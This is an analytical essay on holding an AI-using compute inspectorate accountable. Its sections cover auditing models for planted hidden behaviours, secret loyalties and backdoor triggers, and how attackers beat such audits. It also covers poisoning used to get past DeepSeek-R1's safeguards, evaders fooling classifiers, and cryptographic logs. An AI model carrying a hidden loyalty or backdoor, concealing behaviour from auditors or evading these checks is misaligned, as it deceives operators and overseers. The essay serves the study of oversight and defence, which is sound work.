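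A human team can audit a model blind only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated the exercise. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in four versions of Llama 3.3, making 56 models. The versions differed in how the researchers planted the behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

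With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent. The tool used a second AI model to write many varied fragments of text, which the suspect model continued without the usual chat format. This brought out behaviour that did not appear in conversation. The tool doesn't examine the weights, but it needs control over the input format, which anyone with a copy of the weights has and a public chat service may not allow.

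Looking inside the models helped less. On the easiest group of models, five tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points, which suggests that their value depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points over chat alone.

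One of the planted behaviours resembles an enforcer's favouritism. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely uncovered this, and none of the tools for looking inside it helped. When the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. From that clue, the agent reached the right answer in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

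These figures could be too low for current auditors. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools. But they also warn that behaviour produced by narrow, deliberate training may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops gradually. The agent also knew that there was something to find, while an auditor of a real enforcer wouldn't know this and would risk accusing an honest one. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have.

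A faction that wanted to control the inspectorate would probably choose a secret loyalty over a quirk like flattery. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained such models. Auditors without access to the weights could hardly distinguish them from ordinary models unless they already knew whom the models served.

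The position paper nevertheless calls the threat tractable, because a loyalty has a particular beneficiary. Auditors can give the inspectorate's model the same report under twenty different countries' names and see whether one country gets milder treatment. This test would miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. A more flexible loyalty, where the model judges for itself when to help its beneficiary, would have no fixed trigger to find. Banerjee and Aarne think that models are not yet capable of this but may be soon.

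### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

Auditors who look inside a model do better when they can compare it with an earlier version they trust. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of variants of one base model, each with a known planted behaviour. They then trained a single add-on that makes any of these variants describe its own behaviour when asked. The add-on produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, none of which were used in its training. The auditing agent succeeded in 59 per cent of investigations with it, against 53 per cent with the next best tool in the same comparison. The lead may be smaller, since the best tool reached 58.0 per cent in Sheshadri and colleagues' own runs. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, later improved this kind of training by blending the weights of different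 variants, which made correct descriptions of the AuditBench behaviours 4.7 percentage points more frequent.

The add-on is less good at finding the reason behind a set of behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a copy of the model from the 2025 exercise, which had 52 habits that all served one hidden aim. The model described 16 of the habits but never mentioned the aim. The method also works less well if the base model already has the hidden behaviour when researchers train the add-on. For the two behaviours they tested under this condition, correct descriptions fell from 22 and 26 per cent of answers to 8 and 10 per cent.

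The most striking result from weights alone came in November 2026. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracted the weights of a trusted base model from those of a suspect model and measured how strongly the difference acted on each token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary. These scores revealed nothing on their own, because all further training of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens, so the paper compared them with the scores of several clean models. For a trigger that consisted of the words "Quartz ledger" and a colon, this method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It ranked a genuine trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

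Khilar then simulated an attacker who knew the test and trained against it. The method's success fell to zero, while the backdoor worked as well as before and the model remained just as accurate on normal questions. The method was also tested only on small models, with fewer than a billion weights. Restoring the weights that the test had examined to their original values barely affected the backdoor, which still worked 97 per cent of the time, so the test had detected a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that made the backdoor work.

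*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that switch language in response to a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but such features do not necessarily control what the model does next. An auditor who finds one can't assume that switching it off will make the model safe.

Methods that run the suspect model have also done well on small models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as one in five. The largest model in that test had 14 billion weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which found phrases close in meaning to a trigger but not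 the trigger itself. Such phrases give an auditor a lead.

Methods that classify models from their weights can become much less accurate as models grow. Khilar cites work in which a detector ranked poisoned models above clean ones every time at 1.5 billion weights but only 65 per cent of the time at 7 billion, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Frontier models have so far been no better at reading weights. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models and asked which one they had poisoned. Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs when the poison was present throughout training. When the poison was added only at the end, it chose correctly in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. It never identified the trigger or what the trigger did.

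If the inspectorate publishes weights, it should therefore publish the base model and the intermediate versions as well as the final one. Even this would not help if the base model were compromised. An inspectorate would be easier to audit if it started from a model that someone else had published before the inspectorate existed than if it trained everything itself.

### What publication provides

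Published weights make tests repeatable. A critic who reports that the model treats one country more harshly can publish her test, and the inspectorate's defenders can run it themselves. The inspectorate also can't see which questions the critic asks, so it can't prepare answers for them. Reporters likewise needed Rotterdam's actual model file so they could change one trait at a time and compare the scores.

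Outsiders can also replay past decisions. Suppose the inspectorate closes a data centre and records that the model gave it a suspicion score of 0.93. The owner knows what data her own site sent, so she can run the published model on it. If she gets 0.31, the record, the data or the weights must be false. She can do this without revealing her trade secrets. She can also change the name of the country in the data and see whether the site would have escaped closure elsewhere. She could not learn this from a log of decisions.

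For replay to work, the inspectorate has to record the exact input, the version of the weights and the seed for any random choices. Different chips may round numbers differently, so the two sides need to agree on a margin of error, and a score of 0.929 should not count as fraud. Replay can't show that the readings were genuine, so if the owner's figures and the inspectorate's differ, a third party will need other evidence to decide between them.

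A fingerprint of the weights lets outsiders check that the approved model is the one running. The hardware that reports the fingerprint has the same weaknesses as it does for ordinary code, but without that hardware an enforcer could show auditors one model and deploy another. The fingerprint should also cover the model's standing instructions and the software around it. For example, AuditBench includes models trained on documents about a fictitious assistant named PRISM-4, which showed a hidden behaviour when their instructions told them they were PRISM-4. An auditor who had only the weights might never try that name.

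Published weights also become more useful as a check over time, because auditors can apply next year's methods to this year's model. Khilar's adversary beat the test by training against it, but an enforcer can't train against a test that nobody has invented yet, and it can't alter the copies of its published weights that other people hold. Auditors could keep a new test secret until the inspectorate has released its weights. A backdoor that survives today's audits might be found later, though perhaps too late to prevent the abuse it was meant for.

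### A copy for evaders to practise on

Evaders would get the weights too, and could use them to test 10,000 disguises for a training run in private. The inspectorate would not see the ones that failed. Without the weights, an evader who wants to know whether a disguised run looks innocent has to try it on the real inspectorate and risk losing a data centre. The weights also let her calculate which small changes to the input will lower the score most. Goldwasser and colleagues describe inputs that fool a classifier in this way as a widespread phenomenon, and they exist for honestly trained models too.

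Weights are also a poor secret to rely on, because a leak is hard to repair. The inspectorate would have to train a new model, and a disguise that fools the old model will often fool its successor. Weights are therefore more like the design of a cipher machine than its key, and by Kerckhoffs's principle the inspectorate should assume that evaders will eventually obtain the weights even if it doesn't publish them. That is a reason to limit what depends on the model, but immediate publication can still do harm, because a thief may take years to get the file and may not share it.

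The harm depends on the model's inputs. If it scores reports written by site operators, a practice copy is very useful to an evader, who can rewrite a report for free. If it scores the electricity a site draws, as measured by the grid company, the evader must buy batteries or slow the run to change the input, even though the copy shows her exactly how many batteries she would need.

Random inspections limit how much an evader benefits from studying the model, because nothing she learns about it affects the random selection. Suppose the inspectorate chooses 100 of its 200 annual inspections at random and uses the model to choose the rest. An evader who can always fool the model still has a 2 per cent chance of a visit. If inspectors find nine in ten violations, her chance of being caught is 1.8 per cent. The penalty must then be about 55 times her gain to deter her, compared with about 27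 times if all 200 inspections were random.

A compromise would be to give the weights to technical agencies in several rival states and publish them once the model has retired. Site owners could replay their own cases through a public service that limits the number of queries. Given the black-box result, the service alone would be weak evidence, but the agencies could check its answers against their own copies. More people could leak the weights, and the public would have to rely on the agencies' rivalry to keep them honest. This still seems better than full publication for a model that reads what evaders write, though the case for publishing everything is much stronger when a model's inputs are hard to fake.

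### Training data and verified training

The inspectorate could disclose what went into the model instead of the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of which data a developer used and where it came from, along with filters for poisoned content. In 2025 a security researcher used such poisoning to get around the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1. He had placed text in public code repositories, and the developers then used it for training.

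Inspecting training data works when enough of it is poisoned. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate how concerning samples of training conversations were. It picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, although a larger share of the examples it rated most concerning were then harmless. Real poison can be much rarer. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If those 250 are among a billion documents, someone who reads 100,000 at random has a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing any of them. A program could scan all of the documents, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000, the 250 would be mixed in with 100,000 false alarms.

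Poisoned data may also look harmless. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer dangerous requests when the requests were encoded. The training examples were either innocent or encrypted, so someone reading them might have noticed nothing. Their add-on described the effect at least once in seven of the nine models. It is therefore better to check both the data and the weights than to rely on one in place of the other. Neither would reveal the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the dishonest trainer uses exactly the data that the customer supplied and tampers only with the randomness.

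Disclosing the data also carries risks. The inspectorate's training examples would include trade secrets from real sites, and perhaps reports from informants. Evaders could also learn from them which past disguises had failed. Cleared inspectors could examine the data privately, but they would have to confirm that it was the data the inspectorate had used.

Verified training addresses that problem. The trainer produces a mathematical proof that it ran a specified procedure on specified data, and anyone can check the proof with far less computing than the training took. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, and Goldwasser and colleagues give three ways to do this. The customer can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together. The last seems best for a global enforcer. If ten states each contribute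 a string of random bits and a computer combines them, the result is random as long as at least one state chose its bits at random and no state saw the others' bits before fixing its own.

The proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, a serious obstacle for a large model. The deeper problem, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, is that the method suits a customer who knows exactly what procedure to run and lacks only the computers. If the trainer also supplies the expertise, as an enforcer's engineers would, a proof that they followed their own procedure does not show whether the procedure was a good one. Outsiders would have to agree on the procedure in advance and forbid the small adjustments that engineers normally make during training.

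Verified training could rule out a backdoor that someone planted by tampering with the computation, but not poisoned data or a harmful disposition that nobody planted. For example, nothing suggests that anyone intended the bias in Rotterdam's welfare model. A proof that the city had trained the model exactly as described would have been valid even though the model was biased.

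## Tamper-evident logs and cryptographic commitments

A site owner who wants to replay the decision that closed her data centre needs the record of that decision as it stood that day. The inspectorate keeps the record and could rewrite it before showing it to her. Publishing every record immediately would prevent this, but it would also warn evaders of upcoming inspections. The inspectorate can instead use a cryptographic commitment to fix the contents of a record today and reveal them later.

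### Sealing a record

A hash function calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, that identifies a program or any other file. A hash typically has 256 bits, which programmers write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to work out an unknown file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

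To commit to a message *m*, the inspectorate picks a long random number *r* and publishes

*c* = *H*(*m*, *r*),

where *H* is the hash function. To open the commitment, it reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *c*. The commitment is binding because the inspectorate can't find a different message and random number that give the same *c*. It is hiding because outsiders can't learn *m* from *c* alone. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, except that people can copy it freely and nobody has to guard it.

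Hiding depends on the random number *r*. Suppose the inspectorate published only *H*(*m*), where *m* is the name of the next site it will inspect. An evader could hash all 5,000 site names in a few milliseconds and see which result matched. If the hash also includes a 256-bit *r*, she would have to try each name with about 10<sup>77</sup> possible numbers. The inspectorate needs a new *r* for each commitment, because opening a commitment reveals its *r*, and anyone could then test the 5,000 names against every other commitment that used the same number.

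No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding against someone with unlimited computing power. If *c* fits only one message, such a person could find it, and if *c* fits several, she could switch between them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) favours perfect hiding for very sensitive matters such as national security, and mentions the Pedersen commitment, a well-known scheme that provides it. But Pedersen commitments are binding only if nobody can solve a problem that is within reach of a large quantum computer. An enforcer might be the first to own such a computer, and could then open old commitments to any message it liked. Critics of the enforcer should therefore prefer hashes, which have no comparable known weakness.

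The mathematics does not force the inspectorate to open a commitment. It may refuse, say that it has lost *r*, or turn out to have published a meaningless string. Outsiders then know that it has misbehaved or been careless, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest treating the missing record as courts treat destroyed evidence, by assuming the worst about its contents. No court could impose that rule on a global enforcer, but member states could assume the worst themselves when they next discuss its budget.

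The inspectorate could also cheat by sealing ten contradictory explanations for a closure, then opening the most convenient one and keeping quiet about the other nine. Each commitment therefore needs a public case number and a date by which the inspectorate must open it. Frankle and colleagues, who designed their system for secret court orders, likewise require an expiry date, because American judges often forget to unseal orders once the need for secrecy has passed.

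### One short string for a million records

The inspectorate may soon have a million commitments, and a site owner shouldn't have to download them all to check one. A Merkle tree condenses the whole log into a single hash called the root. Take a log of four entries with hashes *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub>. The inspectorate hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results:

*A* = *H*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>), *B* = *H*(*h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub>), root = *H*(*A*, *B*).

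The inspectorate publishes the root. To show an owner that her record is the third entry, it gives her *h*<sub>4</sub> and *A*. She calculates *h*<sub>3</sub> from her own record, combines it with *h*<sub>4</sub> to get *B*, combines *A* with *B*, and checks that the result equals the published root. If the log held a different version of her record, or none, the inspectorate could not find values that produced the published root.

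The proof for four entries takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Confirming one entry in a log of 1,048,576 therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A similar proof exposes deletion. Suppose the inspectorate adds four more entries, and *C* is the hash that condenses them. The new root is *H*(old root, *C*). The inspectorate reveals *C*, and anyone who kept the old root can check that the new log contains the old one unchanged. If the inspectorate had altered or removed any of the first four entries, no value of *C* would pass this check. The proof takes more hashes when the old log ends at a less convenient point. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an upper limit of ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of *n* entries, which is 21 for a million.

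The log also dates its entries. If newspapers printed the root on 31 January, the inspectorate can't slip evidence it invented in June into January's records. But the date shows only that the record existed by then. An inspectorate planning an improper closure can forge evidence before the closure and log it the day it is forged.

### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed statement that links the site's name to its encryption key. Hundreds of organisations called certificate authorities can issue certificates, and a browser that trusts an authority will generally accept its certificate for any site. Anyone who obtains a false certificate for google.com and can intercept a user's traffic can therefore pose as Google.

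In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. One was used to intercept traffic meant for Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran, according to *Black Tulip* (2012), Fox-IT's report on its investigation for the Dutch government. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and believed by the end of the month that it was contained. The false Google certificate remained valid until after someone posted it publicly on 28 August.

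DigiNotar kept its logs mostly on servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so investigators could conclude nothing from the absence of suspicious entries. Critics would have the same problem with an enforcer that had sole control of its own records.

The DigiNotar attack prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt promising to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. The major browsers reject certificates that lack receipts from at least two logs. Website owners, or companies they hire, check the logs for certificates the owners did not order. Laurie and colleagues say that the logs do not prevent false certificates and only help people notice them.

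In 2015, Google found a draft certificate for google.com that it had never requested, as Opera's *Misissued certificates* recounts. Symantec, the large American security company that had issued it, investigated and admitted issuing 23 unauthorised test certificates. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the public logs. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered, which meant its first investigation had found less than 1% of the total.

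The case is good evidence that a public log can expose what an organisation's internal inquiry has missed. But the penalty came from Google, which could demand that Symantec log all its new certificates from June 2016 because Google controlled a popular browser and could show warnings to visitors if Symantec refused. Nobody would have such power over a global enforcer.

Copying the browsers' rule could still be useful. Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log every certificate, since browsers won't accept an unlogged one. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, would go further and build the public log into the certificate itself. Power companies, banks and the inspectorate's own staff could adopt a similar rule and refuse to carry out a closure unless the order came with receipts from logs that other states run. This would work only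 while the inspectorate needed their help.

Somebody also has to read the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used internet service run by Cloudflare. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the company missed them until outsiders pointed them out. Cloudflare operates such logs itself and alerts its customers to false certificates, but its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. The system also produced so many alerts that Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its own domains.

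Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and called the detection lucky. Unlike browsers, most programs that connect to this kind of service don't require certificates to be logged, so they would also have accepted certificates that Fina had never logged.

### Different logs for different people

A dishonest operator can keep two logs. Suppose the inspectorate gives France a log that includes a raid on a newspaper's data centre and gives everyone else a log without it. The inspectorate only adds entries to each log, so both pass every consistency check. Security researchers call this a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that a split view defeats the checks in their own design, so people still have to trust each log.

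Outsiders can expose a split view by comparing roots. If the inspectorate signs each day's root with a digital signature that nobody can forge, two different signed roots for the same day prove that it has cheated. Anyone can check the proof without trusting France. A root is only 64 characters long, so officials can read it over the telephone and newspapers can print it.

The people comparing roots need a channel that the log's operator doesn't control. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) explains why this is difficult for messaging services. A company that carries its users' messages can alter the roots they send each other. Users could sign their messages, but they would need each other's genuine keys to check the signatures, and they usually get those keys from the same company. Existing systems therefore rely on an outside bulletin board, a blockchain or a separate network.

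Kucherenko and colleagues propose using people's contacts instead. When a user loses her phone and needs a new key, she meets or calls one of her contacts outside the system. Her other contacts accept the new key only when a majority of the people around her confirm it. The researchers prove that every lost key requires at least one such outside conversation. Their design isn't ready for use, since it assumes that every user is always online.

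Governments can compare roots more easily than phone users can, because twenty states could exchange one root a day through their embassies. An enforcer that controlled the world's communications could much more easily deceive isolated citizens, who might never learn what root other people had received.

Comparing roots shows that the operator lied but not necessarily what it was hiding. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, analysed this problem on the web using software that checks security proofs. A root contains no readable certificate, so comparing roots can identify a log with a dishonest operator but not the authority that issued a false certificate. An auditor can identify both if a browser sends in the certificate it accepted, along with the receipts. The auditor checks the certificate with the website's owner and asks the log operators to prove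 that their logs include it.

Google's Chrome browser does this for a random sample of certificates from users who have opted in. If the auditor checks each certificate with probability *p*, and an attacker uses false ones *n* times, the chance of catching the attacker is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Checking one certificate in a hundred would expose an attack on 300 of these users 95 per cent of the time, but an attack on a single user only 1 per cent of the time. An enforcer's worst abuse might well involve a single site, so every owner should check the receipt for her own closure order instead of relying on a sample.

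Treitz points out that the auditor may be dishonest too. It could receive a false certificate, do nothing, and later claim never to have seen it. A signed receipt from the auditor would make it possible to prove the lie. Nobody has yet worked this idea out in detail, but an owner who complained to an international ombudsman about the inspectorate would be wise to ask for a signed receipt.

### Proving that a draw was fair

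Kroll and colleagues show how to redesign the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the United States offers permanent residence to 50,000 people a year, so that officials cannot rerun a draw until they like the result. Some applicants suspected that the government favoured people who had secretly helped it, which could expose winners to reprisals. The State Department had no good way to disprove this suspicion, because its program took random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody could reproduce the draw. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management had led the department to announce incorrect results.

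In the redesign, every random choice comes from one short number called the seed. The program uses it to calculate a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed, so anyone with the seed, the program and the list of entries can repeat the draw. The department would commit to its program and to a secret random number before applications arrived. Outsiders would then add their own randomness, for example by drawing numbered balls at a public ceremony, and the program would combine the two numbers to make the seed.

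The department's commitment would not be enough without the ceremony. If it already knew the entries, it could try thousands of seeds in private and commit to the one that produced the winners it wanted. The ceremony would be enough for a lottery, where nobody minds if the public can work out the result immediately. An inspectorate has to keep the result secret, so it needs both numbers:

1. It publishes its selection program and a numbered list of the 5,000 sites.
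2. It picks a secret random number *s* and publishes the commitment *H*(*s*, *r*).
3. Ten rival states jointly generate a public random number *x*, as they could for verified training.
4. The inspectorate calculates the seed *H*(*s*, *x*), runs the program and obtains the list of sites to inspect.
5. After the inspections, it reveals *s* and *r*. Anyone can then check the commitment, repeat the draw and compare the result with the sites that the inspectors visited.

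Evaders know *x* but not *s*, so they can't predict the draw. The inspectorate fixed *s* before *x* existed, so it can't steer the draw unless all ten states collude with it. If it dislikes the result, it might claim to have lost *s* and ask for another draw. To prevent that, it could use secret sharing to divide *s* into ten pieces and give one to each state. Any seven states could then reconstruct *s*, while six would learn nothing about it. But seven states acting together could also leak the list.

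Whoever runs a draw can also cheat by altering the list of entries. Kroll and colleagues note that the State Department could add fictitious visa applicants and give their winning places to its friends. The inspectorate would be more likely to leave a favoured laboratory off the list, so that the draw could never select it. Visa applicants want their names kept private, but data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. If the inspectorate publishes its list, rivals have a reasonable chance of noticing that a data centre is missing.

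The results of a fair draw can also leak. An employee of an American lottery association installed software on the computer that drew the numbers for a game called Hot Lotto, and used what he learned to buy winning tickets. He was sentenced to ten years in prison. An official who knew which 200 sites the inspectorate would visit this year could sell warnings to their owners, and the draw would still pass every later check. The inspectorate could limit the damage by drawing about four sites each week instead of 200 each January.

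Inspections that follow a tip need a different safeguard, because their sites aren't drawn at random. The inspectorate can log a commitment to its reasons before the visit, so that it can't invent better ones afterward. Evaders can't read the commitment, but its timing may warn them. Frankle and colleagues raise a similar worry about careful criminals who watch for the brief public details of secret court orders. To hide the timing, the inspectorate could publish the same number of commitments every day, adding blank ones as needed and later opening them to show that they were blank.

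### Acts that never reach the log

A log gives outsiders good protection against some of the inspectorate's possible abuses and none against others:

| What the inspectorate does | What outsiders can tell from the log |
|---|---|
| Adds evidence invented in June to January's records | The records no longer match January's root |
| Deletes an embarrassing inspection | The consistency proof fails |
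| Gives two states different logs | The signed roots differ when the states compare them |
| Closes a site without logging the order | Nothing |
| Forges a meter reading and logs it the same day | The false reading has not changed since |
| Logs an alert about a favoured laboratory and sends nobody | No inspection followed, but only if the inspectorate opens the record |

Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone can't make a log match real events. Their partial answer is that somebody else usually witnesses the act. For example, when the police ask a company for a customer's emails but log a different request, or none, the company can tell a judge. It has a reason to do so, because it might otherwise look like an accomplice. But if the police and the company collude, they can log nothing or a consistent set of lies, and every cryptographic check will succeed.

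A data centre's owner could be the witness to an inspection. She and the inspector would both sign a report of when he arrived and what he found, and each would log a commitment to it, the owner in a log run by her own government. The inspectorate could not later omit the visit or make the findings worse without contradicting its own signature. If the inspector refused to sign, the owner could immediately log her own account, which would be weaker evidence but reliably dated.

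Owners can lie too, and one caught with a forbidden training run might log a claim that the inspectors planted the evidence. When two unsigned accounts conflict, outsiders know that at least one is wrong but not which. Honest owners may also keep quiet, because they would be complaining about a body that no court can overrule and that may inspect them again next month. The company in Frankle and colleagues' example, by contrast, can complain to a judge with authority over the police. An owner's government may be harder to intimidate than the owner, which is a good reason for states to keep their own records.

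States could hold evidence about the meters as well as the visits. Each time a meter sent the inspectorate an hourly reading, it could also send ten states a commitment to that reading. Hourly commitments from 5,000 sites would come to about 44 million a year, or 1.4 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, which fits easily on a phone. The states would learn nothing about any site's electricity use. But if an official later altered the readings to show a forbidden run, the altered figures would not match the states' copies. This protection fails if someone has rigged the meter, so the states would also need to test the meters.

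Matching records are weakest where the inspectorate is protecting a friend. A favoured laboratory and a corrupt inspector would both sign a false report of a clean inspection, and the second signature would make it more convincing. A witness with opposing interests would help. The inspectorate makes only 200 visits a year, so a rival state could send an observer on every one. An observer can't help when the inspectorate ignores an alert, because there is no visit to observe. The log would preserve the alert, but it may stay sealed until someone other than the inspectorate and the laboratory can decide which records to open, perhaps by choosing a random sample.

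## Secret law and overseers with security clearance

Some sealed records may never be safe to open. Suppose the inspectorate closes a laboratory that has found a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computing power. The evidence is the method itself, which anyone who reads it can copy. Or suppose the case rests on an engineer's report, and only three people at the laboratory knew the information in it. Publishing the report would reveal her as the source. An honest enforcer would have to withhold the evidence in both cases, so a dishonest one could close any site it liked and give the same excuse.

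Governments usually deal with this problem by showing the secret to a few cleared overseers (outside judges, legislators, lawyers or inspectors) who may not publish it. Some of these arrangements are about fifty years old, so there is evidence of how well they work.

### Facts, methods and law

An enforcer can keep three kinds of secret. Secret facts include the engineer's name and the laboratory's discovery. Secret methods are ways of detecting violations, such as looking for a telltale pattern in electricity use. Secret law is binding rules, or binding interpretations of rules, that the people subject to them may not read. In a post on Just Security, the law professor Dakota Rudesill accepted that some secret facts are inevitable, including military plans and intelligence sources and methods, but treated secret law as a separate problem.

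In *Secret Law* (2018), the law professor Jonathan Manes uses ordinary policing to explain the difference between a secret decision and a secret law. Few people object when a judge seals a search warrant, but almost everyone would object if the law on searches were secret. A sealed warrant hides one decision, which a court can later compare with a public rule. If the rule is hidden too, outsiders can't tell whether the search was lawful, and voters can't ask for a better rule.

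This is a good argument for keeping only facts and methods secret, but publishing a rule can reveal a method. If the inspectorate's manual orders a visit to any site whose power use jumps by 30 per cent overnight, evaders who read it will keep their increases below that threshold. Manes lists preventing such evasion among the reasons governments give for secret law. Although the manual is written as a rule, it only tells officials where to look, so it is better treated as a method. The case against secret law is much stronger for rules that determine what people may do, or what officials may do to them.

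### The secret reading of Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI seek court orders for business records. Anyone could read the statute, but in 2006 the secret court that issues these orders accepted an interpretation that allowed the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, on the theory that the whole collection was relevant to terrorism investigations.

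Campaigners did not know this and spent years lobbying against the possible use of Section 215 to obtain library records. The Justice Department made its interpretation available to members of Congress before they renewed the law in 2011, but under such tight restrictions that few learned of it. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the Patriot Act's original sponsors, later said he would have voted against renewal if he had known.

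Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders in June 2013. By then 14 judges had approved the programme 34 times, according to a Justice Department paper from that August. The court wrote its first full explanation of the legal theory only after the leak.

Outside experts quickly found problems. Analysts could start from a suspicious phone number and follow its contacts for three steps. If every number had 100 contacts, one suspicious number would lead to about a million others. President Obama cut the limit to two steps in January 2014, which would lead to about 10,000 on the same assumption. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the original programme illegal, and Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215. Manes argues that none of this would have happened if the interpretation had stayed secret.

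Publishing the programme's secret legal basis in 2006 would have warned terrorists that the government was collecting phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog whose members had security clearance, later found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Officials could not have known that in 2006, but public criticism might have made them check sooner.

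### The surveillance court

The court in this case was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created in 1978. The Chief Justice chooses its eleven judges from the federal courts. They review the government's requests to watch suspected spies and terrorists. The targets don't know about the requests, so they can't object. From 1979 to 2012 the court rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

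The court looks stricter when the count includes changes to draft applications. The Justice Department reports that in 2025 the court received 257 proposed applications, granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three entirely. It changed or refused 39 per cent of them. The same report lists only eight modifications to final applications for electronic surveillance, because that figure excludes changes to earlier drafts. Neither count distinguishes corrected dates from serious limits on the surveillance.

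A judge who reads only the FBI's application for surveillance can't see what the FBI has left out. The Justice Department's inspector general could read the FBI's files, and in 2019 he reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. A different judge had approved each one. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page had not been a CIA source.

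The inspector general then examined 29 other applications. The FBI's rules require a file of supporting evidence for each application, but the bureau could not find four of the files. He checked the other 25 applications, and all of them contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average. The final figures, published in 2021, were less alarming. The Justice Department confirmed 209 errors in the 29 applications and judged four of the errors material. But the evidence file was missing, destroyed or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications approved between 2015 and 2020.

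An overseer of the inspectorate should therefore be able to choose closures at random and demand the original meter readings and witness reports. If she read only the inspectorate's summary, she would be in the same position as the judges in Page's case.

Since 2015 the court has also been able to call on outside lawyers with clearance as advisers. They argue mainly about new or important questions of law, so they would not normally have looked at an application like those for Page. Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires an annual public report that names them and gives the text of any finding that appointing one would be inappropriate.

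In 2018 the advisers opposed the FBI's rules for searching a database of communications that the government had collected by targeting foreigners. The court agreed that the rules were unlawful, and after an unsuccessful appeal the FBI had to record which of its searches concerned Americans. According to AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025), searches concerning Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024. The FBI and Congress had also tightened the rules in the meantime, so the advisers deserve only part of the credit.

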